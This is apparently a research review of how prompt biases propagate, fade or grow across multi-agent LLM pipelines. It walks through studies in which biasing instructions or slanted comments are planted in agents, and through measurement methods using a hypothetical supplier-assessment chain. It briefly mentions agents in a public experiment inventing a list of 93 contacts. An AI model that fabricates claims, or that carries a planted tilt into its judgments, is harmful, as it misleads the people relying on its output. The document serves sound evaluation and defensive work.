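In all five models, biasing the upstream agent had less effect than biasing the final one. The same was true for the other dataset and for the instruction to favour boys, so the result held in all 20 comparisons. Biasing the upstream agent produced an average strength of 0.034, compared with 0.137 for the final agent.

The design favours this apparent strong attenuation, because the instruction is about judging borderline students and the explanation agent doesn't judge any students. An instruction to watch for risks suits a researcher's job much better. Wu and colleagues also measured only the final predictions, not how far the summary shifted, so the prediction agent's gain can't be calculated.

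### Do biased agents reinforce one another?

Wu and colleagues report that biasing several agents had more effect than biasing any single one. In the two-agent pipeline, biasing both agents had more effect than biasing either one in four of the five models above, but in only seven of all 20 cases. Across those 20 cases, a biased agent in the one-agent pipeline produced an average strength of 0.140, compared with 0.125 for two biased agents working together.

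They make the stronger claim that, in the three-agent pipeline, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Their figures for the maths data and the instruction to favour girls support this in two of the five models.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
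| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error. On the Portuguese data, the joint effect was larger than the sum in three models, but by at most 0.06. Only the result for Gemini-3 on the maths data is large enough to be convincing.

The pipeline's design suggests how that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biased judge upholds half of the prediction agent's disagreements with the statistical model about girls. If the prediction agent is neutral, it disagrees about 10 girls in every 100, and the judge upholds 5 of those disagreements. If the prediction agent is biased too, it disagrees about 30, and the judge upholds 15. A neutral judge would have overruled most of the extra disagreements, so the prediction agent's bias would have had little effect. Wu and colleagues do report that disagreements became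 more common when all the agents were biased.

The statistical model takes no prompt, so no instruction can bias it. With the maths data and the instruction to favour girls, the average strength was 74 per cent lower in the three-agent pipeline than in the two-agent one when only the prediction agent was biased (0.054 compared with 0.205). When every agent was biased, it was only 30 per cent lower (0.157 compared with 0.225).

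The three-agent pipeline also gave the upstream agent more influence relative to the others. For Gemini-3 and Qwen3.6-Plus, biasing the explanation agent had more effect than biasing either the prediction agent or the judge. The prediction agent and the judge both read the explanation agent's summary, so its bias could reach the result by two routes.

### Following a one-off bias from agent to agent

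To tell whether a shift grows or shrinks along a chain, researchers have to measure it at every hand-off. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, did this using the 2025 campaigns to remove 31 legislators and a mayor from office in Taiwan. Three agents in turn judged whether an official should be recalled, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). Each passed its score, confidence and reason to the next. All three had the same evidence from Wikipedia and the officials' own Facebook posts.

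In the biased runs, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. The researchers also ran a matching chain in which no agent saw the comments, and subtracted its scores from those of the biased chain.

| Agent | Shift | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.171 | |
| Second | 0.105 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.078 | 0.74 |

The shift fell by 54 per cent over two hand-offs. Comments against recall had a weaker effect, which also faded, from −0.066 to −0.058 and then −0.047.

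The later agents seem to have gone back to the evidence. Each model had also judged each case on the official evidence alone, and in 366 of 576 hand-offs the incoming score differed from the receiving agent's own judgment. When it differed, the agent changed the score 42 per cent of the time, and on average the scores moved about a quarter of the way towards that judgment. Larger disagreements led to larger corrections. Agents were also more likely to repeat a score unchanged if it came from the same model (76 per cent of hand-offs) than from a different one (53 per cent).

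The packaging writer has no such evidence to go back to, so a bias may fade more slowly in its chain than it did here.

In another version, all three agents saw the comments. The average shift for the second and third agents was only about 0.12, compared with 0.09 when they did not see the comments. The two-number model predicts that a repeated bias like this should accumulate. If the second agent passed on 0.61 of the incoming shift and the comments added another 0.171, its shift would be 0.28. Instead, an agent that read both the comments and its predecessor's verdict moved less than one that read the comments alone, perhaps because the incoming reason already reflected the comments. The two effects did not simply add up, so the earlier arithmetic may overstate how fast some repeated biases grow.

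Most of the influence came through the written reasons. Hsu and colleagues compared message types by measuring how far later agents' judgments were from those they made on the evidence alone. The distance was 0.097 with the full message, 0.067 when agents passed on only the reason, and 0.021 when they passed on only the score and confidence. A reason can state a verdict in words, so this does not show that the arguments themselves were persuasive.

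The first agent's reasons restated a claim from the comments only 4.9 per cent of the time. The other reasons still came with an average shift of 0.147, and they were more negative in tone than those in the neutral runs. An auditor who looked only for borrowed claims would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

The tone of the comments also mattered more than their number. Ten comments with a more extreme tone roughly doubled the shift compared with milder ones, but showing the agent 50 or 100 comments instead of ten did not increase it.

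The experiment covers one political topic, with one run for each condition. Its bias came from slanted comments by strangers, and an agent may treat an instruction in its own prompt differently. Still, it is the only experiment described here that measures a one-off bias at each hand-off against a matching neutral chain.

### Growth without a planted bias

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, by Li, Gao and Wang, reports the opposite pattern. They planted no bias and wrote 70 questions, each asking an agent to choose among three people of different ages, genders and races in nearly the same situation, such as three patients who need the same kidney. The agent gave each person a probability of being chosen and explained its answer. In the simplest system, four identical agents answered in turn, and each read the original question and the reasons of all earlier agents.

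The researchers counted any departure from equal probabilities as bias and measured it with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. In their worked examples with three options, the coefficient is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.267, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.400. The formula in the main text omits the two thirds and would give 0.4 and 0.6, but the ratio between two agents' scores is the same either way. The table converts the published averages back into gaps.

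| Model | Gap for the first agent (points) | Gap for the fourth agent (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 | 1.42 |
| Step-1 | 10 | 13 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 24 | 1.65 |
| GLM-4v | 23 | 29 | 1.29 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 | 1.52 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 22 | 18 | 0.80 |

The gap grew in seven models and shrank in Gemini-1.5-pro, although Li, Gao and Wang say simple chains consistently amplify bias. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

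Giving the agents different professions, such as doctor and lawyer, or different tasks did not stop the growth in most models. An agent told to reflect on the earlier analyses reduced the gap in six of the eight models, and in the two DeepSeek models it brought the gap below the first agent's. The summariser that came next widened the gap again in all six.

The researchers also tried three more complex arrangements, in which some agents read the work of several others. In all three arrangements, the final summariser had a larger gap than the judge at the start, whichever model was used. Those two agents had different instructions, though, so their roles may explain some of the difference.

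The mixed-model result that Bosnjakovic cites comes from a fully connected network of this kind. After four rounds, the Gini coefficient was 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both models. In a separate test of simple chains, the gap grew more when each agent received all the earlier reasons rather than only the latest.

A larger gap does not always mean a worse answer. In the kidney example, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old. The first agent gives the 50-year-old a probability of 0.8 because a younger patient is likely to benefit for longer, and the last agent raises this to 0.9. Many doctors would agree with the first agent, but the researchers count only a probability of one third as unbiased. In a hiring example, one candidate claims 100 years of experience, and the agents sensibly mark him down.

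The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure which group an agent favours, so it stays the same if one agent strongly favours the youngest person and the next favours the oldest equally strongly. Li, Gao and Wang found that the last agent in a DeepSeek-V3 chain tended to choose younger people, women and Black people, but they don't report whether the first agent had the same preferences.

The prompts probably contributed. They told every agent to consider "age, race, gender" and other characteristics, and the researchers never ran the chains without those words. The results therefore can't show whether the agents amplified their own bias or kept responding to the shared instruction.

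The study's best-known example compares runs with and without the added sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Three people aged 40, 60 and 90 apply for an American work visa. Without the sentence, the youngest gets a probability of 0.4. With it, the first agent gives the youngest 0.6, and the other three agents each give 0.7. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro according to the main text, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro according to the appendix.

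Most of that shift appeared in the first agent's answer. The later agents also saw the sentence and mentioned it in their reasons, so this is a repeated bias. This single case shows how much one harmless-looking sentence can affect a choice when little else separates the options, but it's weak evidence that later agents amplify the effect.

### Networks in which agents keep influencing one another

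A biased agent writes only once in a chain, but in a network it can repeat itself every round. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) simulated 50 agents that discussed a policy for ten rounds, reading one another's opinions and reasons each round. Opinions ran from −2 to +2. Up to ten agents stayed at +2 throughout, while the rest started between −1 and +1 and could move by one step per round. All the agents ran on Llama 3.2.

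Berjawi and colleagues compared the results with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread. In their version, a neutral agent's new opinion is half its original opinion plus half the average of the other agents' opinions. The language-model agents moved much further than the formula predicted, which the researchers interpret as amplification.

However, the formula keeps pulling each neutral agent back toward its starting opinion, and nothing in the language-model agents' instructions does this. Without that pull, the formula becomes simple averaging, in which each agent adopts the average opinion of the others. The table compares the shifts after ten rounds on AI safety regulation. The averaging figures were calculated for this report and assume that the neutral agents' opinions start at zero on average.

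| Biased agents (out of 50) | Friedkin–Johnsen, as reported | Simple averaging | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 |

The Llama agents moved further than the stubborn agents in the formula, but not as far as agents that simply averaged. Whether they amplified the bias depends on which comparison is right.

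On the other three topics, the neutral agents drifted towards the position assigned to biased agents even in runs that had none. The drift was 0.66 for vaccine mandates, 0.78 for immigration and 0.77 for climate change, more than a third of the shift with ten biased agents. For climate change, the shift was smaller with two biased agents (0.61) than with none. The model's own leaning therefore explains a good part of the movement on these topics. The researchers did not test biased agents at −2, which would have pushed against that leaning.

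In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studies agents that judge one another's work. Each of three agents has a weight for each of five ways of answering a question, such as step by step or by analogy. An agent answers a question in two ways, another agent picks the better answer, and the weight for the winning approach goes up. Liu measures influence by how far an agent's weights have moved after 20 rounds, relative to their original size. For pairs of agents running on the same DeepSeek model, average influence was between 0.14 and 0.30.

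Multiplying these coefficients along a chain gave 0.0126 on average over four runs, and Liu concludes that less than 2 per cent of the original preference survives. That doesn't follow, because a coefficient of 0.2 means that the weights moved by a fifth of their size and doesn't show what share of the judge's preference the agent took on. Weights can also move when there is no preference to pass on. When Liu replaced the judging agents with coin flips, the average coefficient was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real agents from three developers. Multiplying three coin-flip coefficients gives 0.005.

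Liu also claims that the same agents amplify preferences when all of them judge one another. The evidence is a table of influences, treated as a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue (the factor by which repeated multiplication eventually stretches a list of numbers) is above 1. But Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. Take two agents that influence each other by just 0.1:

| | From agent A | From agent B |
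|---|---|---|
| To agent A | 1 | 0.1 |
| To agent B | 0.1 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue is 1.1. In this setup, even slight mutual influence counts as amplification. Liu admits that the test is "nearly tautological" and suggests setting the self-influences to zero. With that change, the eigenvalues for the real agents fall to 0.39 and 0.30, below the threshold of 1.

In a direct test, all three agents judged one another, and the variety of their approaches fell by only 0.9 to 1.6 per cent in a single run. The weights started equal, so even random changes would have reduced the variety. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that chains suppress preferences or that networks amplify them.

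### Why the results differ

The designs of the other four experiments explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Agents exposed to the bias | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | The first of three, or all three | The same chain without the comments | The one-off shift fell by 54% |
| Wu and colleagues (two agents) | Either or both | The same pipeline without the instruction | Upstream bias had a quarter of the effect of downstream bias |
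| Li, Gao and Wang | All, through a shared prompt | The first agent in the same chain | The gap grew in seven of eight models |
| Berjawi and colleagues | Two to ten of 50, in every round | The agents' own starting opinions | The shift generally grew with the number of biased agents |

One difference is whether the bias enters once or repeatedly. A repeated bias can grow even when every agent weakens what it receives, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In the DeepSeek-V3 chain built by Li, Gao and Wang, the gaps for the four agents were 20, 25, 26 and 28 points. The two-number model gives 20, 25, 26 and 27 if each agent adds 20 points of its own and passes on only 25 per cent of the gap it receives. The bias can therefore appear to grow by a factor of 1.39 with a gain of only about a quarter, although the averages can't show whether successive agents favoured the same person.

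Access to the original input also matters, but only if the input helps answer the question. The Taiwanese evidence gave later agents definite information they could go back to. In the three-way choices, later agents could also see the original question, but it described nearly identical people, so an earlier agent's reasons could determine the choice. Unlike the packaging writer, the final agent in each of these experiments did not have to rely entirely on another agent's account of the case.

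Agents in a network have more chances to influence each other than agents in a one-way chain, because they hear the same view from several others or in several rounds. An experiment that runs a network for ten rounds with a stubborn minority therefore provides little evidence about a one-way chain with two hand-offs.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Hsu and colleagues tested nine combinations and orders of models. The arrangement appeared to matter when they compared the results with each agent's own judgment from the evidence alone, but it made no detectable difference when they used neutral chains as the baseline. The conclusions differed because passing judgments along changed the scores even when no agent had seen the comments. Studies that compare a chain only with its first agent can't distinguish that ordinary change from an amplified bias.

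All five studies used systems built for research, not pipelines that organisations were using for their own work. The invented list of 93 contacts described earlier came from agents in a public experiment, but it was a false claim that somebody could check rather than a prompt bias. To document a case of prompt bias, an organisation would have to keep its old prompts and rerun its pipeline without the sentence suspected of causing the bias.

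## How can drift be measured across a pipeline?

A company can test its own chain with matched runs like those that Hsu and colleagues used for the recall campaigns. In the packaging chain, where the suspect is the sentence "Pay particular attention to risks" in the researcher's prompt, the steps would be:

1. Choose a set of past suppliers whose outcomes the company knows, or on which its experts agree, and save the documents the researcher will read.
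2. Run the chain on each supplier twice, once with the sentence and once without it, and change nothing else.
3. After each agent has written its text, ask a copy of that agent for the chance of a serious loss, from 0 to 100 per cent. Record the number but don't pass it on.
4. Repeat the neutral run to find out how much the estimates vary when nothing has changed.
5. For each supplier and each text, subtract the neutral estimate from the biased one.
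6. Average these differences for each text and calculate a 95 per cent interval.

Saving the documents gives both runs the same pages, whereas a live search could return different ones. Keeping the number out of the hand-off means later agents read only what they normally would. Comparing the estimates with the known outcomes shows whether the sentence makes them more or less accurate. Hsu and colleagues measured only how far the comments moved the judgments, because people dispute whether an official deserves recall and there were no right answers to compare against.

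Suppose the company tests 126 suppliers and, for each text, the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the mean is 20/√126, or 1.78 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. The figures below are invented.

| Text | Neutral estimate | With the sentence | Mean shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 18% | 23% | 5 points | 1.5 to 8.5 |
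| Analyst's assessment | 19% | 26% | 7 points | 3.5 to 10.5 |
| Writer's page | 19% | 23% | 4 points | 0.5 to 7.5 |

The analyst may have changed the shift even though the intervals for the notes and the assessment overlap. Suppliers with a large shift in the notes will usually have a large one in the assessment too, so the company should subtract the notes' shift from the assessment's for each supplier. If these differences have a standard deviation of 8, the average increase of 2 points has an interval of 0.6 to 3.4. Hsu and colleagues similarly found overlapping intervals when they compared showing comments to all three agents with showing them only to the first, but a case-by-case comparison still found a difference in the later agents' scores (p = 0.017).

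### How many suppliers are enough?

The number of pairs needed to detect an average shift is approximately

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)²

With 1.96, the chance of reporting a shift in either direction when none exists is at most 5 per cent. With 0.84, the chance of detecting a real shift, known as power, is 80 per cent. For a shift of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20, the required sample is 7.85 × 400/25, or about 126 pairs.

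Halving the shift quadruples the number of pairs needed, to about 500. A test large enough for the researcher's notes may therefore be too small for the manager's page. If the shift has faded from 5 points to 2, the company needs about 785 pairs to detect what is left, so a non-significant result at the end of the chain doesn't show that the bias has disappeared.

The pairs should also come from different suppliers. Running one supplier 126 times would give a precise answer about that supplier but very little about the rest. Hsu and colleagues ran 288 chains for each condition, but these covered only 32 cases, so they grouped the results by case in their analysis.

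The company can use the repeated neutral runs to decide whether to add more runs or more suppliers. Suppose the estimates for one supplier vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 12 points. The difference between two runs then has a noise variance of 2 × 12² = 288. The total variance is 20² = 400, so the remaining 112 comes from the sentence affecting some suppliers more than others. Averaging four runs of each prompt would reduce the noise variance to 72 and the total to 184. The company would then need 58 suppliers instead of 126, but 464 runs instead of 252. Extra runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when the company has no more suppliers to add.

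### Finding the responsible agent by substitution

A shift in the assessment could come from the notes, the analyst's own prompt or both. To separate them, the company saves the researcher's notes from a neutral run and a biased run, then gives each version to the analyst. It does this once with a clean analyst prompt and once with the suspect sentence added. Invented results might look like this:

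| | Neutral notes | Biased notes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the sentence | 20% | 23% |
| Analyst with the sentence | 24% | 29% |

The biased notes alone raise the estimate by 3 points, and the analyst's prompt alone raises it by 4. Together they raise it by 9, so 2 points appear only when both are present. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, as it was when the Taiwanese agents read both the comments and an earlier verdict.

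The same method can narrow down which part of the message matters. The company could keep all ten facts but move the adverse ones to the end, or remove the researcher's opinion and keep the facts. When Hsu and colleagues changed what agents passed on, they checked that the first agent's scores stayed the same. The first agent receives no message from another agent, so a change in its scores would have meant that something else differed between the runs.

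*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) compared eight models' decisions with no preceding message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a biased one, keeping the prompts otherwise identical. Comparing only the no-message and biased-message conditions would mix the effect of the bias with the effect of receiving any message. Within each scenario, the study used the same neutral message for every bias, so one oddly worded message could distort several comparisons. Using several neutral messages would reduce that risk.

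The models in the study were also set to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation. A company that runs its chain with another setting should test with that setting, because the most probable answer may not shift by the same amount as the average answer.

### Measuring how much an agent passes on

An agent's gain is a ratio of two shifts, so it is unreliable when the incoming shift is small. Suppose the company gives the analyst notes with known shifts and gets these invented results:

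| Shift in the notes (points) | Shift in the assessment (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5.4 | 0.54 |
| −5 | −2.1 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 0.61 |

If the analyst halves every shift, measurement errors of less than a point can still make it appear to reverse small negative shifts and amplify small positive ones, as in the two middle rows. The ratio is undefined when the incoming shift is zero.

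A straight line through all six points gives a much steadier answer:

outgoing shift = 0.5 + 0.56 × incoming shift

The slope, 0.56, estimates s in the two-number model, the share that the analyst passes on. The intercept, 0.5, estimates a, the push from the analyst's own prompt. That prompt is clean here, so the 0.5 is probably noise.

Planting shifts of known size also keeps the company from underestimating the slope. If it used shifts that arose naturally in the notes, it would have to measure them, and noise in those measurements would make the slope too shallow. For example, if the true shifts and the measurement errors both had a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope would fall from 0.56 to 0.28, and the agent would appear to pass on half as much of each shift as it really does.

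*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) used slopes to study how agents pick up values from one another. An agent read five earlier responses, some of which the researchers had pushed towards endorsing or rejecting a value such as social power. A model scored the incoming and outgoing responses from 0 to 10. Averaged over 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. It also varied greatly by value. For one small model, three values the researchers picked out had slopes of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98, so the slope for one kind of bias may be a poor guide to the slope for another.

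To measure drift across a whole network, Liu and colleagues divide the change in the final output by the size of the planted shift. The ratio should be fairly stable because the planted shifts are meant to be large. However, they average the absolute values of the changes, so random changes add up. A company should keep the sign of each change so that random changes tend to cancel.

Planted errors can also help separate mistakes that agents carry forward from mistakes that arise later, as in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026).

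### Choosing what to measure

A risk estimate captures only one effect of a biased prompt. Other measures suit other questions, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Directional shift | Average estimates with and without the sentence | Increases for some suppliers that cancel decreases for others |
| Concentration | How unevenly the chain favours the available options | Which option it favours |
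| Semantic similarity | How close two texts are in meaning, according to software | Whether the change favours or harms the supplier |
| Omission counts | Adverse and favourable facts lost at each hand-off | Changes in wording, order or emphasis |
| Calibration | Estimated chances and what later happened | Biases too small to detect with the available outcomes |
| Decision changes | Final recommendations in the two runs | Shifts that don't cross the threshold |

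Favor Bias Strength, the measure used by Wu and colleagues, is directional, while the Gini coefficient in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* measures concentration. Semantic similarity helps measure how much a text has changed, but "the flood risk is low" and "the flood risk is high" can receive similar scores because they share a subject and most of their words.

Omission counts are most useful when the company counts adverse and favourable facts separately. Suppose an analyst agent reads five of each. With a clean prompt it leaves out two of each, but with the suspect sentence it leaves out four favourable ones. Both runs omit four facts, but the first assessment has three facts on each side, while the second has five against the supplier and one in its favour.

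Calibration is the only measure in the table that shows whether the estimates are right, but it needs a lot of data. If the chain gives a group of suppliers a 14.2 per cent chance of serious loss when the true figure is 10 per cent, the company would need about 500 outcomes to detect the error with 80 per cent power. The company also never learns what would have happened with the suppliers it rejected, so if the chain rejects too many, some of the evidence of that error will be missing.

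Decision changes are easier to explain to a manager, but they need a neutral comparison as well. Suppose the sentence changes the recommendation for 21 of 126 suppliers, while two neutral runs differ for nine. Some of the 21 changes may then be noise. The direction of the changes helps separate the sentence's effect from noise. If the two runs are equally strict, noise should reverse about as many recommendations each way. If 18 of the 21 changes are from acceptance to rejection, the sentence has probably made the chain stricter.

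### When a language model is the judge

Reading hundreds of reports is slow, so researchers often use another language model as a judge to score them. If the judge overrates the emphasis on risk by the same amount in every text, subtracting the neutral text's score from the biased text's score removes the error. If the judge becomes less sensitive as the emphasis grows, the subtraction underestimates the shift. For example, on a 10-point scale, people might give the neutral text 5 and the biased one 7, while a judge that rates almost every text near the top of the scale might give them 9 and 9.5. The measured shift would then be half a point instead of 2 points.

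A judge built on the same model as the agents may treat the same level of caution as normal. Its own prompt can also add a bias. In Liu's experiments on agents that judge one another, one judge was told to avoid favouring any style of reasoning, while another was told that it valued step-by-step reasoning. A company that asks its judge to "look for anything alarming" is giving it a version of the sentence suspected of causing the drift.

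The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies in which language models simulated groups of people. It used six models to judge whether each study's prompts steered the agents towards the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe. GPT-5.6 found no steering in 28.0 per cent of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found none in 73.1 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

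The company should not tell the judge which run a text comes from, and it should have people score a sample of the same texts. It can also plant a known number of risks in some texts and check that the judge's scores rise accordingly. Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for claims borrowed from the comments, although GPT-4.1 had written some of the texts. To limit mistakes, they accepted a match only if the judge could support it with an exact quotation.

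### How one instruction changed a telephone game

Two runs can be compared fairly only if the rest of the prompt stays the same, including instructions that look harmless. *The PIMMUR Principles* shows how much one such instruction can matter. It repeated an earlier telephone-game simulation that instructed agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The new version ran 100 chains per condition, five for each of 20 starting texts. Each chain had 15 agents, all running on a GPT-3.5 model from early 2024.

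In the first condition, the agents received the original instruction. In the second, they were told to relay the message, with no mention of accuracy. In the third, they were told to be "as inaccurate as possible". Software then scored how similar each message was in meaning to the starting text.

Messages drifted from the original faster when agents were not told to be accurate (p < 0.0001). On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the estimated extra loss was 0.011, apparently for each hand-off, which would add up to about 0.15 by the end of the chain. The agents in the earlier simulation therefore preserved messages well partly because they were told to.

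The study found no statistically significant difference between saying nothing about accuracy and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079). That is weak evidence that the two conditions were the same. The estimated difference was 0.044, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.005 to 0.093, so a sizeable difference is still possible. The similarity scores also can't show whether the messages became more cautious.

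For the packaging company, a sentence such as "Summarise the findings accurately" may therefore affect how much of a shift survives. The company should include the sentence in both the neutral and the biased runs, and test again if it changes the wording. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty in their network experiment. They didn't vary the instructions systematically, so they can't say how much the rule limiting each agent to one step per round influenced the result.

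Another check is to reword the prompt while keeping its meaning. In another of the audit's experiments, removing an instruction to show confirmation bias reduced the share of agents that believed a fake news story by 23 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the comparison with reworded prompts, the reduction was 16 points, and the margins of error overlapped widely. If the effect of "Pay particular attention to risks" vanished when the company used a synonym, the effect would have depended on that particular phrase rather than being a general response to instructions about risk.

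Test cases should also look like everyday work. In the audit, six recent models were given the instructions from the simulations and asked what each experiment was about, and they were right 65.2 per cent of the time. Models might not work this out without being asked, and working it out might not change their behaviour. But ordinary supplier files give them fewer clues to the purpose of the test than obviously artificial cases do.

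### Following claims from agent to agent

An average score can improve at a hand-off because the agent corrected its input or because it deleted part of it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each response into factual claims and scored how unsupported the claims were, from 0 to 1. For each hand-off, they calculated the change in the average score, both as an absolute difference and as a share of the incoming score.

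In the three-agent chains, the average fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of 0.64. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. To see why, the researchers matched each claim with the closest one in the next agent's text.

| What happened to the claim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still unsupported | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
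| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or removed) | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

The later agents corrected many claims, but some of the improvement came from saying less. The packaging company could match claims in the same way and label each as adverse or favourable. This would show which facts the analyst dropped and which warnings it strengthened. The original score would miss a one-sided selection of true facts.

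Some of the fall in the average score may also reflect differences between the models. The reported averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models, the final score was lowest with Llama last (0.263 and 0.271) and highest with GPT-5.3 last (0.326 and 0.338). GPT-5.3 still scored better in last place than in first, where it averaged 0.418, so position probably made some difference too. Comparing each chain with a matched neutral chain avoids this problem.

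To avoid division by zero, their relative measure adds 0.00000001 to the incoming score before dividing. The ratio is still unreliable, because if the score rises from 0 to 0.01, the formula gives a relative increase of about a million.

### Monitoring a chain in use

Once the chain is working on real suppliers, the company may have its logs but no neutral runs. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes two measures that need only the logs. The paper defines "structural drift" as changes in how strongly successive messages depend on one another.

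The first measure, closure, checks whether what one stage sends is what the next stage receives. It could reveal that a summarising step had removed part of a message. The second, contribution, measures how much a message helps to predict the reply:

contribution = 1 − (uncertainty about the reply given the message and the replier's previous message) / (uncertainty given the previous message alone)

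Suppose replies fall into two types and the previous message gives no clue which will come next, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If knowing the new message reduces the uncertainty to 0.8 bits, the contribution is 0.2 bits. The researchers used software to sort messages into two to four types by meaning.

They applied the measures to 2,171 conversations between people, 58 between a person and a model, and eight between models. As a check, they replaced each message in some of the conversations involving models with one from another turn. The measured contribution typically fell by 87 to 92 per cent, depending on how they chose the replacement, which shows that the measure is sensitive to which message came before which reply.

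But it is far from a working alarm. The logs contained no known faults in closure, so the researchers couldn't test whether the closure measure detects them. Contribution was measurable on both sides in only 24 of the 58 conversations between a person and a model, all of which involved the same person. Like any ratio, it becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so Hafez and colleagues discard such cases. They have not set an alert threshold or measured how often alerts would be false.

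A more basic problem is that contribution may not change at all in response to a prompt bias. If the researcher starts listing more risks and the analyst follows the notes as closely as before, the link between their messages is unchanged. The method is also meant for conversations of at least 25 turns, whereas the packaging chain has two hand-offs and no replies. The paper suggests applying the method to each stage of a longer pipeline but does not test this.

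The company would learn more about a prompt bias by rerunning a random sample of live cases without the suspect sentence and withholding those results from the manager. If it assessed 2,520 suppliers a year, a 5 per cent sample would give 126 pairs of results.

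## What reduces the drift, and at what cost?

Once the company knows where its chain shifts, it can change the prompts, the hand-offs, the later agents or the final estimate. In the two-number model, a better prompt reduces a, the push an agent adds. Most other remedies reduce s, the share of an incoming shift an agent passes on. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from other problems, such as false figures or agents that defer to one another, so the company would still need to test each one with matched runs.

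### Taking the tilt out of the prompts

The easiest remedy is to delete "Pay particular attention to risks". If a shared template has put the sentence in every prompt, deleting it from the later ones also helps. In the earlier example, three agents each added 4 points and passed on 0.57 of any shift they received. Deleting the sentence from only the analyst's and the writer's prompts would cut the final shift from 7.6 points to 1.3.

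The company can then ask for good and bad news in the same form: "For every finding that could change the estimate, say whether it raises or lowers the chance of a serious loss, and give the figure and the source." A fixed quota would be worse, because if a supplier has eight serious faults and two strengths, asking for five of each would leave out three of the faults.

Deleting the sentence also removes some caution that the company may have wanted. The company can restore that caution by lowering its rejection limit, which lets anyone see how cautious the company is.

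This remedy fails if the tilt comes from somewhere else, such as the job title "risk analyst" or the model itself. A developer could then add a warning against the bias. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose forecasts tended to extend recent trends. A paragraph explaining the bias reduced it but did not remove it. After the researchers retrained the model on suitable examples, the bias was no longer statistically significant, but retraining needs data and access that many companies lack.

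Longer instructions don't necessarily work better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly, while a four-step procedure for making rational decisions did not. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several published debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models. When given one of these prompts, Llama 3 70B tried to rewrite every sentence and never answered the question.

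### An example of a hand-off record

The next place to act is the text that passes between agents. Instead of a paragraph, the analyst could send the reviewer a record with fixed fields, like this invented one:

| Entry | Content | Effect on risk | Source | Uncertainty | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3 of 40 trial deliveries were late | Raises | Delivery log, March | Possible port strike; true rate roughly 3 to 20% | – |
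| F2 | The only warehouse is on a flood plain | Raises | Site survey, page 4 | No flood in 30 years | – |
| F3 | The factory passed its last audit | Lowers | Audit certificate | Audit is 14 months old | – |
| J1 | Delivery risk is high | Raises | Judgement | No estimate | F1 |
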